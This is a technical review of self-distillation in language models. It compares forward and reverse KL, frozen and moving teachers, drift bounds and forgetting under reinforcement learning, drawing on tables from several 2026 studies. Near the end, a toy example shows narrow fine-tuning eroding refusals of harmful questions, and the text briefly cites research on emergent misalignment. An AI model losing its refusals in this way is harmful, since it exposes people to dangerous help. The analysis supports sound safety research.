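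Reverse KL doesn't always preserve old behaviour either. It heavily penalises a student for producing something to which the teacher gives almost no probability. In Kaur and colleagues' example, the informed teacher gave the word "but" about 1/330,000 of the student's probability. If the student's probability there were 0.1, and all other tokens counted as one alternative, forward KL would lower the logit of "but" by 0.10 and reverse KL by 1.15. Reverse KL leaves confident habits in place, but it can quickly remove a habit that the student shows only sometimes, such as stopping to check its work.

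### Experiments that changed the direction

The mathematics implies that forward KL should have its largest advantage when the student lacks what it is meant to learn from the teacher, and Zhu and colleagues' results fit this. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking on tasks where a model acts in a simulated environment, and also measured retention. The next table compares these results with those of the other two groups. All scores are on scales of 0 to 100.

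| Test | Who wrote the text | What it measured | Before | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, recent news | Dataset | Learning | 1.5 | 38.0 | 11.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues, tool calls | Dataset | Learning | 34.0 | 66.3 | 55.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, science tasks | Student and teacher | Learning | 6.3 | 23.1 | 27.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, following instructions | Student and teacher | Retention | 71.3 | 65.7 | 74.3 |
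| Liu and colleagues, open-ended requests | Student and teacher | Retention | 41.3 | 36.4 | 43.6 |
| Li and colleagues, images | Student | Recovery of lost performance | 68.6 | 82.3 | 82.8 |
| Pang and colleagues, general utility | Student | Retention | 62.4 | 69.1 | 68.9 |

In the news test, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 400 questions about events after its training data ended. They paraphrased the questions and answers for training and tested with the original wording, so that memorising a sentence wouldn't be enough. With reverse KL, the model barely learned the facts. Reverse KL worked better on tool calls, which the model could already partly handle, but still scored 10.6 points below forward KL.

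The source of the training text mattered about as much as the direction of KL. SDFT, with forward KL on the student's own text, scored only 10.3% on the same news questions.

| Who writes the text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 38.0 | 11.0 |
| Student | 10.3 | Not tested |

Even with forward KL, a student trained on its own text has difficulty learning a fact that it rarely produces. Suppose a name has three tokens, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.01 at each step. Forward KL gives a strong training signal for the first token wherever the name should begin. But at first the student samples that token only once in 100 attempts, so it is rarely trained to produce the second. It is trained to produce the third only after sampling the first two, which happens once in 10,000 attempts. Training on a fixed answer that contains the name covers all three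 tokens from the start.

Student-written text doesn't always prevent this kind of learning, since SDFT did well on new facts in the test by Shenfeld and colleagues. Their model was larger, their dataset had many questions about the same facts, and their teacher was given a whole article as well as an answer. Zhu and colleagues made four passes through 400 examples in batches of 32, or only about 50 updates. They tried several learning rates for SDFT and found only marginal gains, but a longer run might have narrowed both gaps. They also didn't report results on old benchmarks for the reverse-KL runs, so it's unclear whether the model that learned less also forgot less.

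The experiment by Liu and colleagues is the strongest direct evidence that reverse KL protects old abilities. A small Qwen3 student proposes each action in a multi-turn task, such as finding an object and cooling it in a fridge. When the student and a larger teacher disagree, the teacher is more likely to replace the student's whole turn with its own. The training text mixes turns from both models, with less from the teacher as the student improves.

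The teacher generated some of the tokens in this mixture, but sampled tokens give a correct estimate of reverse KL only if the student generated them. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply the loss on the teacher's tokens by π/q, the student's probability divided by the teacher's. In the two-token example, the new token would get a weight of 0.001/0.9, or about 0.001. This corrects the average, but it also restores reverse KL's weak training signal for tokens the student is unlikely to generate.

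Replacing reverse KL with forward KL lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter student's success on all seven kinds of task, by between 1.1 and 4.4 points. It also turned small gains on two old benchmarks into losses. The same happened with a 0.6-billion-parameter student, whose instruction-following score rose from 60.1 to 64.3 under reverse KL but fell to 55.8 under forward KL. The forward-KL students also learned less on the new tasks, so their greater forgetting is unlikely to result from learning more.

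Several features of the experiment limit how far this applies to self-distillation. The teacher was a different, larger model, and imitating it may have caused part of the rise above the original scores. A small student can't reproduce a larger teacher exactly, and in that case the two directions of KL should lead to different results even after long training. In self-distillation, the student has the same network as its teacher but lacks the extra information in the teacher's prompt. Liu and colleagues also don't say which task they trained the models on before testing them on the old benchmarks.

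The prompts help explain the ranking for learning. They listed the commands the student could use, so the right action was seldom as improbable as a name missing from the student's training data. When the student already gives the right tokens a reasonable probability, reverse KL isn't at much of a disadvantage, and a student with limited capacity may benefit from concentrating on one good course of action.

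Li and colleagues found that the two directions of KL gave averages only half a point apart on student-written text. Changing who wrote the text gained them 4.7 points, though they made that comparison with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### When the teacher's signal is weak

Pang and colleagues show that the effect of KL direction can depend on the teacher. They wanted a model to stop revealing facts about certain people, some of them fictional, while keeping its other knowledge. Losing those facts was deliberate, so it doesn't count as forgetting here, but the rest of the model's knowledge can be used to test retention. The teacher's prompt told it to refuse questions about these people. The student had no such instruction and learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to the student's own answers.

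At first, the teacher refused when it wrote the answer itself, but once the student had begun to state a fact, the teacher mostly favoured continuing it. Only the first few tokens carried a strong signal to refuse, and the student had assigned high probability to a different opening. Pang and colleagues measured how much of the original answers Llama2-7B still reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.99 before training, 0.74 after training with reverse KL and 0.04 with forward KL. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 0.93, 0.55 and 0.003. The model's general utility, a combined score for other knowledge, was at most 0.01 lower with forward KL than with reverse KL.

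This would be expected if reverse KL cannot easily teach an opening to which the student assigns low probability. However, when Pang and colleagues restricted the loss to the first token, forward KL did much better than reverse KL on Llama but slightly worse on Qwen, so this can't be the whole explanation. The direction hardly mattered once they gave the teacher some extra SFT to strengthen its refusals throughout an answer, which provided a strong signal at every position. Both directions then reduced the score to about 0.003 on both models, and general utility differed by less than 0.01.

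### What the target contains

These small differences in utility probably have another cause. Pang and colleagues also trained on ordinary questions, for which the frozen teacher had no instruction to refuse, so the target included the old behaviour. When they removed those questions, Qwen3-8B's utility fell from 0.64 to 0.02, even though the run still used reverse KL and the student's own text. Trained on a target that contained only refusals, the model lost its other knowledge, or at least stopped expressing it. Llama's utility fell only from 0.69 to 0.66, so the damage also depends on the model. But the Qwen result shows that reverse KL on a model's own text does not by itself preserve old behaviour. This agrees with the mixture model, in which the target determines whether old behaviour survives.

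The target also includes the teacher's alternatives at each token. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of GCD with SFT isolates the effect of these alternatives fairly well, because both methods use forward KL and the same fixed answers. SFT trains toward a probability of 1 for each example token, whereas the GCD teacher leaves some probability for other wordings. Zhu and colleagues trained on tool calls and then compared the probabilities at positions where the teacher's prediction was uncertain.

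| Model | Probability of the example token | Probability of the base model's five likeliest alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| After SFT | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| After GCD | 0.86 | 0.10 |

GCD kept twice as much probability on the old alternatives as SFT did, but both removed most of it. The effect on old benchmarks was correspondingly small, with GCD's average ranging from 0.3 points below SFT's to 1.4 points above across seven comparisons on tool calls and news. Softer targets on the new task's answers seem to do little to preserve abilities that those answers don't exercise.

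Pulling the target closer to the base model can also make the model learn less. Zhu and colleagues added a forward-KL penalty towards the base model to SFT, much as *PG-SFT* does, and tested it on the news questions. At a strength of 0.1, the model learned about as much as with SFT, but at 0.3 and above it learned far fewer of the new facts. They didn't report how the penalty affected retention.

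### A test that would separate the causes

None of these experiments compares both directions on both kinds of text and measures retention in every case. A decisive test would start all four combinations from the same model and use the same frozen teacher, prompts and number of training tokens. The teacher would generate the fixed answers, so that switching to student-generated text didn't also change the target. The loss would use the full next-token distributions, because estimates from single sampled tokens add noise that differs between the two directions.

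Each combination of KL direction and text source would need its own range of learning rates, since the same rate produces steps of very different sizes under forward and reverse KL. Researchers would then compare scores on old benchmarks at equal accuracy on the new task. They would need two new tasks, one that the model can already partly do and one that requires facts it lacks. On the second, reverse KL may never reach the accuracy needed for a fair comparison, which would also be informative.

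Another run could test whether the student has to keep writing new text as it trains. Researchers would save all the text the student wrote during an on-policy run, shuffle it, and train a new copy of the base model on it with the same teacher and loss. If this copy forgot as little as the original student, the benefit would come from what the text contains, and developers could generate the text once and reuse it. If it forgot more, the model would have to keep writing its own training text as it changed.

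## When drift stays bounded during training

SDFT and many SDPO runs use an EMA teacher, so the student and teacher move towards each other. This feedback loop can help, because the teacher improves as the student does, but it can also reinforce unwanted behavior.

Drift is bounded if the model can only move a limited distance from the base model, however long training lasts. Small steps don't guarantee this, because many small steps in one direction add up. Close agreement between student and teacher doesn't guarantee it either, because the two can move away from the base model together.

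### A teacher pulled towards a fixed point

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan extend their two-component model to cover this loop. They describe the student by two quantities, its share of old behaviour and the position of its new component, and describe the teacher in the same way. Call these states S and T. A third state, the anchor A, stands for the behaviour that the demonstration recommends, and it never changes. At step k, the student takes a gradient step on reverse KL towards the current teacher, and the teacher then moves towards a blend of the student and the anchor:

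Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ − η ∇KL(student ‖ teacher),

Tₖ₊₁ = (1 − α) Tₖ + α [(1 − λ) Sₖ₊₁ + λA].

Here η is the student's step size, α is the EMA rate and λ is the strength of the pull towards the anchor. With λ = 0, the teacher is a plain moving average of the student. Writing |S − T| for the distance between two states, they prove that

|Sₖ₊₁ − Tₖ| ≤ κ |Sₖ − Tₖ|,

|Tₖ₊₁ − A| ≤ (1 − αλ) |Tₖ − A| + α(1 − λ) |Sₖ₊₁ − Tₖ|.

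The factor κ is below 1 and depends on the step size and the curvature of the loss. The first inequality means that each student step removes at least a fixed fraction of the gap between the student and the teacher. The second means that the teacher approaches the anchor, except for a disturbance from the student that shrinks as this gap shrinks.

The teacher moves after the student does, so following the loop for several steps also requires the gap after that move. The teacher's update rule gives

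|Sₖ₊₁ − Tₖ₊₁| ≤ (1 − α + αλ) |Sₖ₊₁ − Tₖ| + αλ |Tₖ − A|.

Suppose κ = α = 0.5 and both distances start at 1. With λ = 0.5, the student's first step reduces the gap to 0.5. The teacher's distance from the anchor is then at most 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, and the new gap is at most 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625. The table continues the calculation and repeats it without the pull.

| Step | Gap, with pull | Teacher to anchor, with pull | Gap, no pull | Teacher to anchor, no pull |
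|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 1.33 |

With the pull toward the anchor, both distances eventually shrink by about 18% per step, and the student and teacher converge on the anchor. Without it, they converge on each other sooner, but possibly at a point further from the anchor than where the teacher began. The pull is much slower at a realistic EMA rate. With α = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, the bound on the teacher's distance from the anchor takes at least 139 steps to halve.

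The theorem also limits the size of the loss gradient with respect to the old component's position when that position is already correct. At each step, this size is at most a constant times the sum of the gap and the distance to the anchor. In the example with the pull, the gaps add up to at most 4 and the distances to the anchor to at most 6, however long training runs, so the gradient sizes add up to at most 10 times the constant.

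This total would be finite even without the pull, however. If student and teacher agree exactly, the loss is at its minimum and there is no push, wherever the anchor is. A remark after the theorem therefore bounds the push by the gap alone, and without the pull the gaps add up to only 1.33. The pull determines where training ends. It also matters once the student's steps contain random errors, as they do in practice. Without it, nothing brings the pair back after an error, and the point on which they agree wanders further as training goes on.

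According to the same remark, the total push is exponentially small when the old and new components are far apart. The proof relies on the gap shrinking geometrically from its initial value, which can't be right in general when there is a pull. SDFT starts with identical student and teacher weights, so the bound would keep the gap at zero, but the anchor immediately pulls the teacher away. The conclusion still holds with a larger constant because the gaps have a finite sum.

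The student converges on the anchor, so it ends up with the same error. If the ideal outcome is 75% old behaviour and the demonstration's anchor has 60%, the student ends at 60%, and longer training won't correct this.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs five conditions:

- The student starts near the teacher, and the teacher starts near the anchor. How near depends on the curvature of the loss.
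- The student's steps are small enough for that curvature.
- The teacher's new component stays at least a minimum distance from the old one throughout training.
- The teacher's share of old behaviour stays above a fixed positive limit, and so does the anchor's.
- The pull towards the anchor is stronger than zero.

The fourth condition comes close to assuming the result. It assumes that the anchor contains some of the old behaviour, and the student converges on the anchor, so the student can't lose all of that behaviour. The condition on distance is also hard to check for a language model, where old and new behaviour may be close together at the start of training.

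Training in this model updates only the share and the new component, so the old component stays fixed. The theorem bounds the total gradient that the old component would receive if it were trained too. It applies to a model with a handful of parameters and uses exact averages rather than samples. It does not bound how many points a language model loses on a benchmark, because that would require knowing how a change in shared weights affects answers to other prompts.

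### A demonstration read by a changing model

In SDFT, the teacher's weights are a plain moving average of the student's, so no fixed anchor pulls on the weights. Because the teacher keeps changing, the same demonstration may make it favour one behaviour at the start of training and another after 200 steps.

Suppose a single number measures some habit of the model, such as the log-odds of writing a confident phrase rather than a hesitant one. Suppose also that the demonstration always raises the teacher's number by the same amount, d, above what its weights would produce without it, and that the student closes half of its gap to the teacher at each step. The table gives the student's distance from the base model in units of d.

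| Teacher | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| EMA, 1% per step | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| EMA, 5% per step | 5.6 | 15.1 |
| The student's current weights | 50 | 150 |

With a frozen teacher, the student learns the demonstration's effect once and then stops drifting. If the teacher is instead an exponential moving average (EMA) of the student, its weights also take on that effect, and the demonstration then adds the same amount again, so the student keeps drifting. A slower EMA delays this drift but does not bound it.

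The drift stops if the demonstration's effect fades as the model learns. The theorem assumes this, because its anchor's pull weakens in proportion to the remaining distance. The assumption seems reasonable for facts, since showing the teacher a name changes little once the student knows it. It is less reasonable for style, because a model with the answer in its prompt may always write more confidently than one without it.

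Kim and colleagues saw something like the second case when they trained their seven-billion-parameter reasoning model with SDPO. With a 5% EMA teacher, the student's answers shortened more sharply and its accuracy fell further than with a frozen teacher. They suggest that a student trained to be more confident becomes a teacher that is more confident still. Robert and Qader point to another way of controlling the loop, by giving the teacher less information as training proceeds. That would shrink d in the calculation above, and if d fell by a fixed percentage at each step, the total drift would be finite even with a moving teacher.

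### Two methods with a frozen reference

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also analyse two methods that have a fixed point of comparison. In TTT-Discover, which uses a KL penalty towards the fixed reference, any positive penalty keeps some old behaviour if the old and new components don't overlap, because the penalty for removing the last of it rises without limit. If they do overlap, a weak penalty lets the old share fall to zero, because the new component can itself produce outputs that look old.

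Even when old and new behaviour don't overlap, the share of old behaviour that survives can be tiny. Suppose 75% of the reference is old behaviour, new behaviour earns a reward of 1 and old behaviour earns 0, and rewards are weighted by η = 1. The optimal share of old behaviour is then 54% with a penalty of strength 1, 37% at 0.5 and about 0.5% at 0.1. A model with such a small share has in practice forgotten the old behaviour, although it meets the formal definition of keeping it. When the two components are well separated, the old component itself hardly moves, so the danger is that the model loses the old behaviour rather than distorts it.

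OAPL, a reinforcement-learning method for reasoning, draws its training answers from a frozen, older copy of the model. It trains the current model so that the log ratio of its probabilities to the frozen copy's matches how much better each answer scored than a baseline. The target is the frozen copy reweighted by reward. Without overlap, if that copy has an old share b, the target's old share is

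b · exp(r_old/τ) / [b · exp(r_old/τ) + (1 − b) · exp(r_new/τ)],

where r_old and r_new are the rewards for old and new behaviour, and a larger τ makes the reweighting milder. This share is positive whenever b is, and it is zero when b is zero. OAPL can therefore keep only what its reference contains, and can't recover behaviour that the reference has already lost.

The theorem covers a single phase with one frozen reference. Replacing the reference with the newly trained model starts another phase, which compounds the reweighting. Suppose τ = 1, the new behaviour earns a reward of 1 and the old behaviour earns 0. If training reaches its target in each phase, the old behaviour's share falls from 75% to 52% after one phase, then to 29%, 13%, 5% and 2%. Each phase keeps some of the old behaviour, but nothing limits the loss over many phases. Periodically replacing a self-distillation teacher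 with the student poses a similar risk.

### How quickly the teacher should change

*Denser ≠ Better*, the study in which SDPO collapsed during sequential training, also compared ways of updating the teacher. It trained the four-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics for 50 steps. Some runs used a continuous EMA, while others updated the teacher every ten steps and froze it in between. The published averages combine two mathematics benchmarks with three tests of science, logic and general knowledge, so the next table separates the mathematics scores from the rest.

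| Teacher | Mathematics | Other tests | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.3 | 76.9 | 67.4 |
| Frozen | 70.4 | 72.9 | 71.9 |
| EMA, 5% per step | 56.7 | 71.1 | 65.3 |
| Moved 40% of the way every ten steps | 69.8 | 73.2 | 71.8 |
| Replaced by the student every ten steps | 71.3 | 74.0 | 72.9 |

The run with the 5% EMA teacher did worst overall, mostly because the student learned less mathematics. It scored 13.7 points below the frozen-teacher run on mathematics but only 1.8 points below it on the other tests. All four runs lost ability outside mathematics. The loss was 2.8 points when the teacher was replaced every ten steps and 4.0 points when it was frozen, which is a small difference.

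Two of the teachers moved at the same average speed. One took an EMA step of 5% at every training step, which would carry it about 40% of the way to a stationary student in ten steps, and the other jumped 40% of the way once every ten steps. The mathematics score was 13 points higher with the jumps. The simple calculation with a constant shift can't explain this result, because it predicts nearly the same drift for both. The paper attributes the damage to small random changes in the teacher, which the loss passes to the student at every token before the next change arrives. A teacher that stays fixed for ten steps gives the student a consistent target.

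Lower EMA rates were harder to tell apart. After training on mathematics, the average over a partly different set of six benchmarks was between 68.4 and 69.1 for every rate from zero to 2%, but 63.7 at 5%. Training on tool calls gave no clear trend. The frozen teacher scored highest, at 68.2, followed by the 5% EMA at 67.2, while the 1% EMA scored lowest, at 64.8. Fifty steps are also too few to test the teachers that update most slowly, because at a rate of 0.5% the original weights still make up 78% of the teacher at the end.

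Faster updates did much more harm when the loss included the model's reasoning as well as its final response. The table gives scores after training on mathematics with this loss.

| Teacher | AIME | GPQA (science) | Separate tool-call benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 38.1 | 58.6 | 66.5 |
| EMA, 1% per step | 37.7 | 56.3 | 66.9 |
| EMA, 5% per step | 8.1 | 40.5 | 34.4 |

This is better evidence about forgetting than the main comparison, because the model had not trained on science or tool calls, and the 5% teacher lowered its scores by 18 points in science and 32 in tool calls. It also suggests that the safe rate depends on how much of the text the loss covers.

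### Longer runs

A schedule that works for 50 or 100 steps can fail later. In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a method close to SDPO and varied how often they replaced the teacher with the student. In 100-step runs on chemistry questions, replacing it every 50 steps gave the best accuracy, 75.5%, compared with 71.3% for a 4% EMA and 69.7% for a frozen teacher. Replacing it every two steps gave only 22.5%. Replacing it at every step made answers so long that the researchers stopped the run after 16 steps.

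They then extended training to 300 steps.

| Teacher, chemistry | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen from the start | 73.8 | 72.5 |
| Replaced every 50 steps until step 100, then frozen | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| EMA, 4% per step | 79.8 | 71.3 |
| Replaced every 50 steps | 74.4 | 0.0 |
| Replaced only after passing three checks | 80.9 | 80.6 |

The schedule that performed best at 100 steps was the worst by 300. Its accuracy fell from 74.4% at step 187 to zero at step 189 and did not recover. The schedule had copied the student into the teacher at step 150, when the student was unusually erratic. Later copies came from a student that had already degenerated into repetition. The schedule also collapsed in all three chemistry runs and all three biology runs, between steps 120 and 230. It did not collapse on physics or tool calls, though its final tool-call score was well below its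 peak.

The EMA teacher didn't collapse, but it kept drifting. The entropy of the student's next-token choices, a measure of their randomness, rose from about 0.7 to 3.0 during training, and the student's score fell more than eight points from its peak. This resembles the steady drift in the calculation above more than the convergence in the theorem.

Guo and colleagues conclude that a teacher needs periods in which it doesn't change, but their 100-step results only partly support this. Replacing the teacher every 10 or 20 steps also leaves such periods, yet it gave 66.9% and 62.9%, below both the EMA and the frozen teacher. The best schedule replaced the teacher only once before the final step, so its result may be due as much to the small number of replacements as to the pauses between them.

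Their own method replaces the teacher only when three conditions hold. At least 30 steps must have passed since the last replacement, the average reward must have risen by at least 0.05 since then, and no recent answer may be more than 3.2 times the average length. On chemistry, the method replaced the teacher at steps 45, 85 and 130 and not again. Removing the reward condition led to collapse at step 218, while removing either of the others lowered final accuracy without a collapse. The method also finished ahead of the EMA teacher on the other three tasks, by 1.4 points on biology, 4.3 on physics and 5.5 on tool calls.

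The reward check partly replaces the theorem's anchor, because it ties the teacher to something outside the loop. But it requires a way to score answers during training, and SDFT was designed for tasks without one. All these results also concern accuracy on the task being trained, so they show when self-distillation destroys a model, but not whether a stable schedule preserves abilities that the task doesn't use.

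### Why other studies disagree about freezing

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a model's safe behaviour in widely used languages to teach it to behave safely in others, and measures the effect on its other abilities. A frozen teacher gave the best balance between safety and general ability. Updating the teacher with an exponential moving average (EMA) of only 1% reduced general ability, with slight gains on one safety test, and a 5% EMA caused a severe collapse in both safety and general ability.

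Other studies favour a moving teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT was stable with a frozen teacher but consistently less accurate than with an EMA teacher, because the frozen teacher didn't benefit from what the student had learned. *It Takes Two* (2026), which trains a model to share personal information only where appropriate, found that using the student's current weights as the teacher was unstable and that a fixed teacher became out of date. It therefore used an EMA teacher that moved 0.1% of the way towards the student at each step. A rate of 1% could give better final scores but made training less stable. In 500 steps of training on image generation, *PE-OPSD* (2026) found that 0.1% worked best, 1% was slightly worse, and 10% badly damaged the images. With a frozen teacher, the student stopped improving too early.

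The studies probably disagree partly because their tasks differ. In the multilingual study, the base model already has the behaviour the student needs, so a teacher that changes can only lose it. In the others, the student has to go beyond what the original model can demonstrate, and as it improves, it can become a better teacher than that model.

Comparing EMA rates without the length of training is also misleading. The original weights still make up 61% of the teacher after 500 steps at 0.1% or 50 steps at 1%, but less than 1% after 100 steps at 5%. Much of the evidence for a slow EMA therefore comes from teachers that were still mostly the original model, and we can't infer much from it about what happens once the original weights make up almost none of the teacher.

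*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) doesn't fit this pattern. Every moving teacher it tried on Qwen3-8B substantially outperformed a frozen one. At each step, its EMA teachers moved 30% to 70% of the way toward the student's weights, far above the rates that caused collapse elsewhere. The best reached 65.4% accuracy, while average accuracy with the frozen teacher was 41.0% at step 50. Answers were about 8,700 tokens long with the frozen teacher, compared with 18,400 in one of the best EMA runs, so the frozen teacher may have hurt accuracy by shortening the reasoning. Fast updates evidently don't harm every method, but these runs were too short to rule out a later collapse.

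A trust-region, or proximal, teacher may follow the student, but only within a limited distance of a reference model. A fixed reference limits how far the teacher can move, as the theorem's anchor does, but without requiring a reward. Robert and Qader describe comparing frozen, EMA, gated and proximal teachers, all given the same information, as an open problem. To test whether drift is bounded, such a comparison would have to run for hundreds of steps and track the student's KL divergence from both the base model and the teacher.

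## Whether small drift on a new task protects other behaviour

A stable teacher can keep a model's answers to the new task's prompts close to the base model's. But forgetting happens on other prompts, where this drift is not measured. Shenfeld and colleagues present the link between drift on the new task and forgetting as an empirical law. If the law held everywhere, a developer could tell whether the model's other behaviour was safe by measuring only that drift during fine-tuning.

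### How well drift predicts forgetting

Chen and colleagues checked the law on their own runs. They estimated the same quantity, KL(π₀ ‖ π), from 100 examples in the new task's evaluation set. The next table gives the drift, followed by the average drop on other tasks in percentage points, for their two smallest models. Self-SFT trains on correct answers that the base model generated before training.

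| Base model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

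GRPO drifted least and forgot least in every row, as the law predicts. The law is a poor guide to which of the two kinds of SFT forgets more, since the run that drifted further forgot less in four of the six rows. It is even less accurate across tasks. The Qwen model drifted only 3.0 nats and lost 14 points after self-SFT on MMLU, but drifted 34.9 nats and lost less than one point after GRPO on Countdown.

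Over these 18 runs, the correlation between drift and drop is 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues reported 71% for language models, but they fitted a curve and trained many versions of one model under different settings. Chen and colleagues pooled two models and three tasks, with one setting per method, and their measure of forgetting included safety prompts and competition mathematics.

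Pooling the tasks is probably the main reason the overall correlation is much lower than the correlation within each task, which is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Drift on Countdown is more than ten times as large as on the other two tasks, perhaps because the KL divergence of a whole answer grows with its length. Each task has only six runs, so the within-task correlations mostly reflect the gap between GRPO and SFT. Still, drift looks like a fair guide to which of two runs on the same task will forget more, but a poor guide to which tasks cause more forgetting.

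### A bound on the old task's own prompts

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that a different drift does limit forgetting. It compares the same two models on the old task's prompts. For one such prompt, let P be the old model's distribution over answers and Q the new model's. Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, and let f(y) be the reward of answer y rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The expected loss of reward is then

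B · Σ (P(y) − Q(y)) f(y).

The sum is largest if f is 1 wherever P exceeds Q and 0 everywhere else, in which case it equals the total variation between P and Q. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most √(KL(P ‖ Q)/2). Luo and colleagues then average over the old prompts. The average of several square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so

change in reward ≤ B √(K/2), where K is the average of KL(P ‖ Q) over the old prompts.

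Suppose the old model is right 80% of the time on every old prompt and the new one 70%, with nothing else changed. Then K is 0.026 nats, and the bound allows a loss of 11.3 percentage points, close to the true loss of 10. The bound can also be very loose. If a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training swaps those probabilities, K is 1.76 nats and the bound allows a loss of 94 points, although accuracy has not changed.

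Long answers weaken the guarantee further, because K is the average KL per token multiplied by the number of tokens. For 500-token answers, the bound is as follows.

| Average KL per token | K | Largest possible loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00004 | 0.02 | 10 points |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 50 points |
| 0.004 | 2 | 100 points |

In the last row the bound rules out nothing. It is useful only when the model has barely moved on the old prompts.

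Drift on new prompts can bound K only if the two sets of prompts overlap. If no prompt is more than c times as common in the old task as in the new one, K is at most c times the drift on the new task. But if even one old prompt never appears in the new task, as is the case for almost every pair of real tasks, c is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Any protection must then come from how the network generalises, which the bound does not describe.

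### Two models that look the same on the new task

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model can either answer a prompt directly or do something else, which for a harmful request means refusing. The log-odds of a direct answer depend on several features of the prompt. One weight applies when the prompt mentions chemistry, and another when it is phrased as a question.

The new task consists of chemistry questions, so both features are always present. The base model answers them directly half the time. Training raises the log-odds of a direct answer by 2, which takes the rate to 88%. It can do this by raising either weight by 2 or both by 1. A harmful question about something other than chemistry has only the second feature, and the base model complies with 5% of these.

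| Change to the weights | Drift on new prompts | Compliance with harmful questions | Drift on harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry +2 | 0.43 | 5% | 0 |
| Chemistry +1, question +1 | 0.43 | 12.5% | 0.03 |
| Question +2 | 0.43 | 28% | 0.18 |

The three models respond identically to every chemistry question, so any measurement on the new task gives the same result for all three, even though one has kept its refusals and another has lost almost a quarter of them. The damage would also be easy to miss in an average over tokens, because if the harmful answers are 500 tokens long, 0.18 nats is less than 0.0004 nats per token.

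Ordinary gradient descent produces the middle row because both features occur in every training example, so both weights get the same update. A run that drifts further on chemistry also drifts further on harmful questions, so drift predicts forgetting well as long as the task stays the same. Another task would share different features with harmful questions, so the same drift would do more or less damage. Chen and colleagues' runs show this pattern.

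Changes carry over in this way in real language models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared models' internal activations before and after fine-tuning on narrow data that made them misbehave more broadly. The activations shifted similarly on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts, with moderate to high overlap in direction. Drift on the new task therefore gives some information about changes on other prompts, but how much depends on the task and the model.

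### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

Luo and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had overstated how well RL preserves a model's abilities because they tested it on old benchmarks. A model may have seen similar material many times in pretraining, which would make those abilities easier to keep. They therefore trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text, on five datasets in turn, all released between May and October 2025. The datasets cover medical images, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts.

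The next table shows results for the four-billion-parameter model. The middle columns show average accuracy over the five tasks, just after the model learned each one and again at the end of the sequence. The last column shows the average score on 11 other benchmarks, where the base model scored 59.5. GSPO is related to GRPO, and CPO is the remedy Luo and colleagues propose.

| Method | Just after learning | At the end | Other benchmarks |
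|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | Not reported |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

SFT lost about 22 points between learning a task and the end of training, GSPO lost 14, and GRPO without a penalty lost 11. RL still caused less forgetting than SFT, as in the earlier studies, but far more than the near-zero losses Chen and colleagues found. It lowered scores on the other benchmarks by six to nine points. *CFA* also found more forgetting under RL in models that process images, so the type of model may explain the difference as much as the age of the datasets does.

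GRPO's usual KL penalty covers only the new task's prompts. Luo and colleagues conclude that it restricts learning without reliably improving retention, but their figures are more favourable. With the penalty, the four-billion-parameter model lost 6.5 points instead of 10.9, and the two-billion-parameter model lost 6.5 instead of 11.6. The smaller model also learned seven points less, however, so it finished lower than it did without the penalty. For text-only models, Chen and colleagues found that the penalty made a clear difference only when they trained Llama models on IFEval. A penalty on the new task's prompts seems to give other behaviour some protection, but how much it reduces learning varies.

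*RL Forgets!* also attributes to Shenfeld and colleagues the view that this penalty partly explains why RL causes little forgetting, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not use the penalty in their language-model runs.

The remedy, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), tries to limit K without access to the old prompts. For small changes in the weights,

K ≈ ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢᵒˡᵈ)²,

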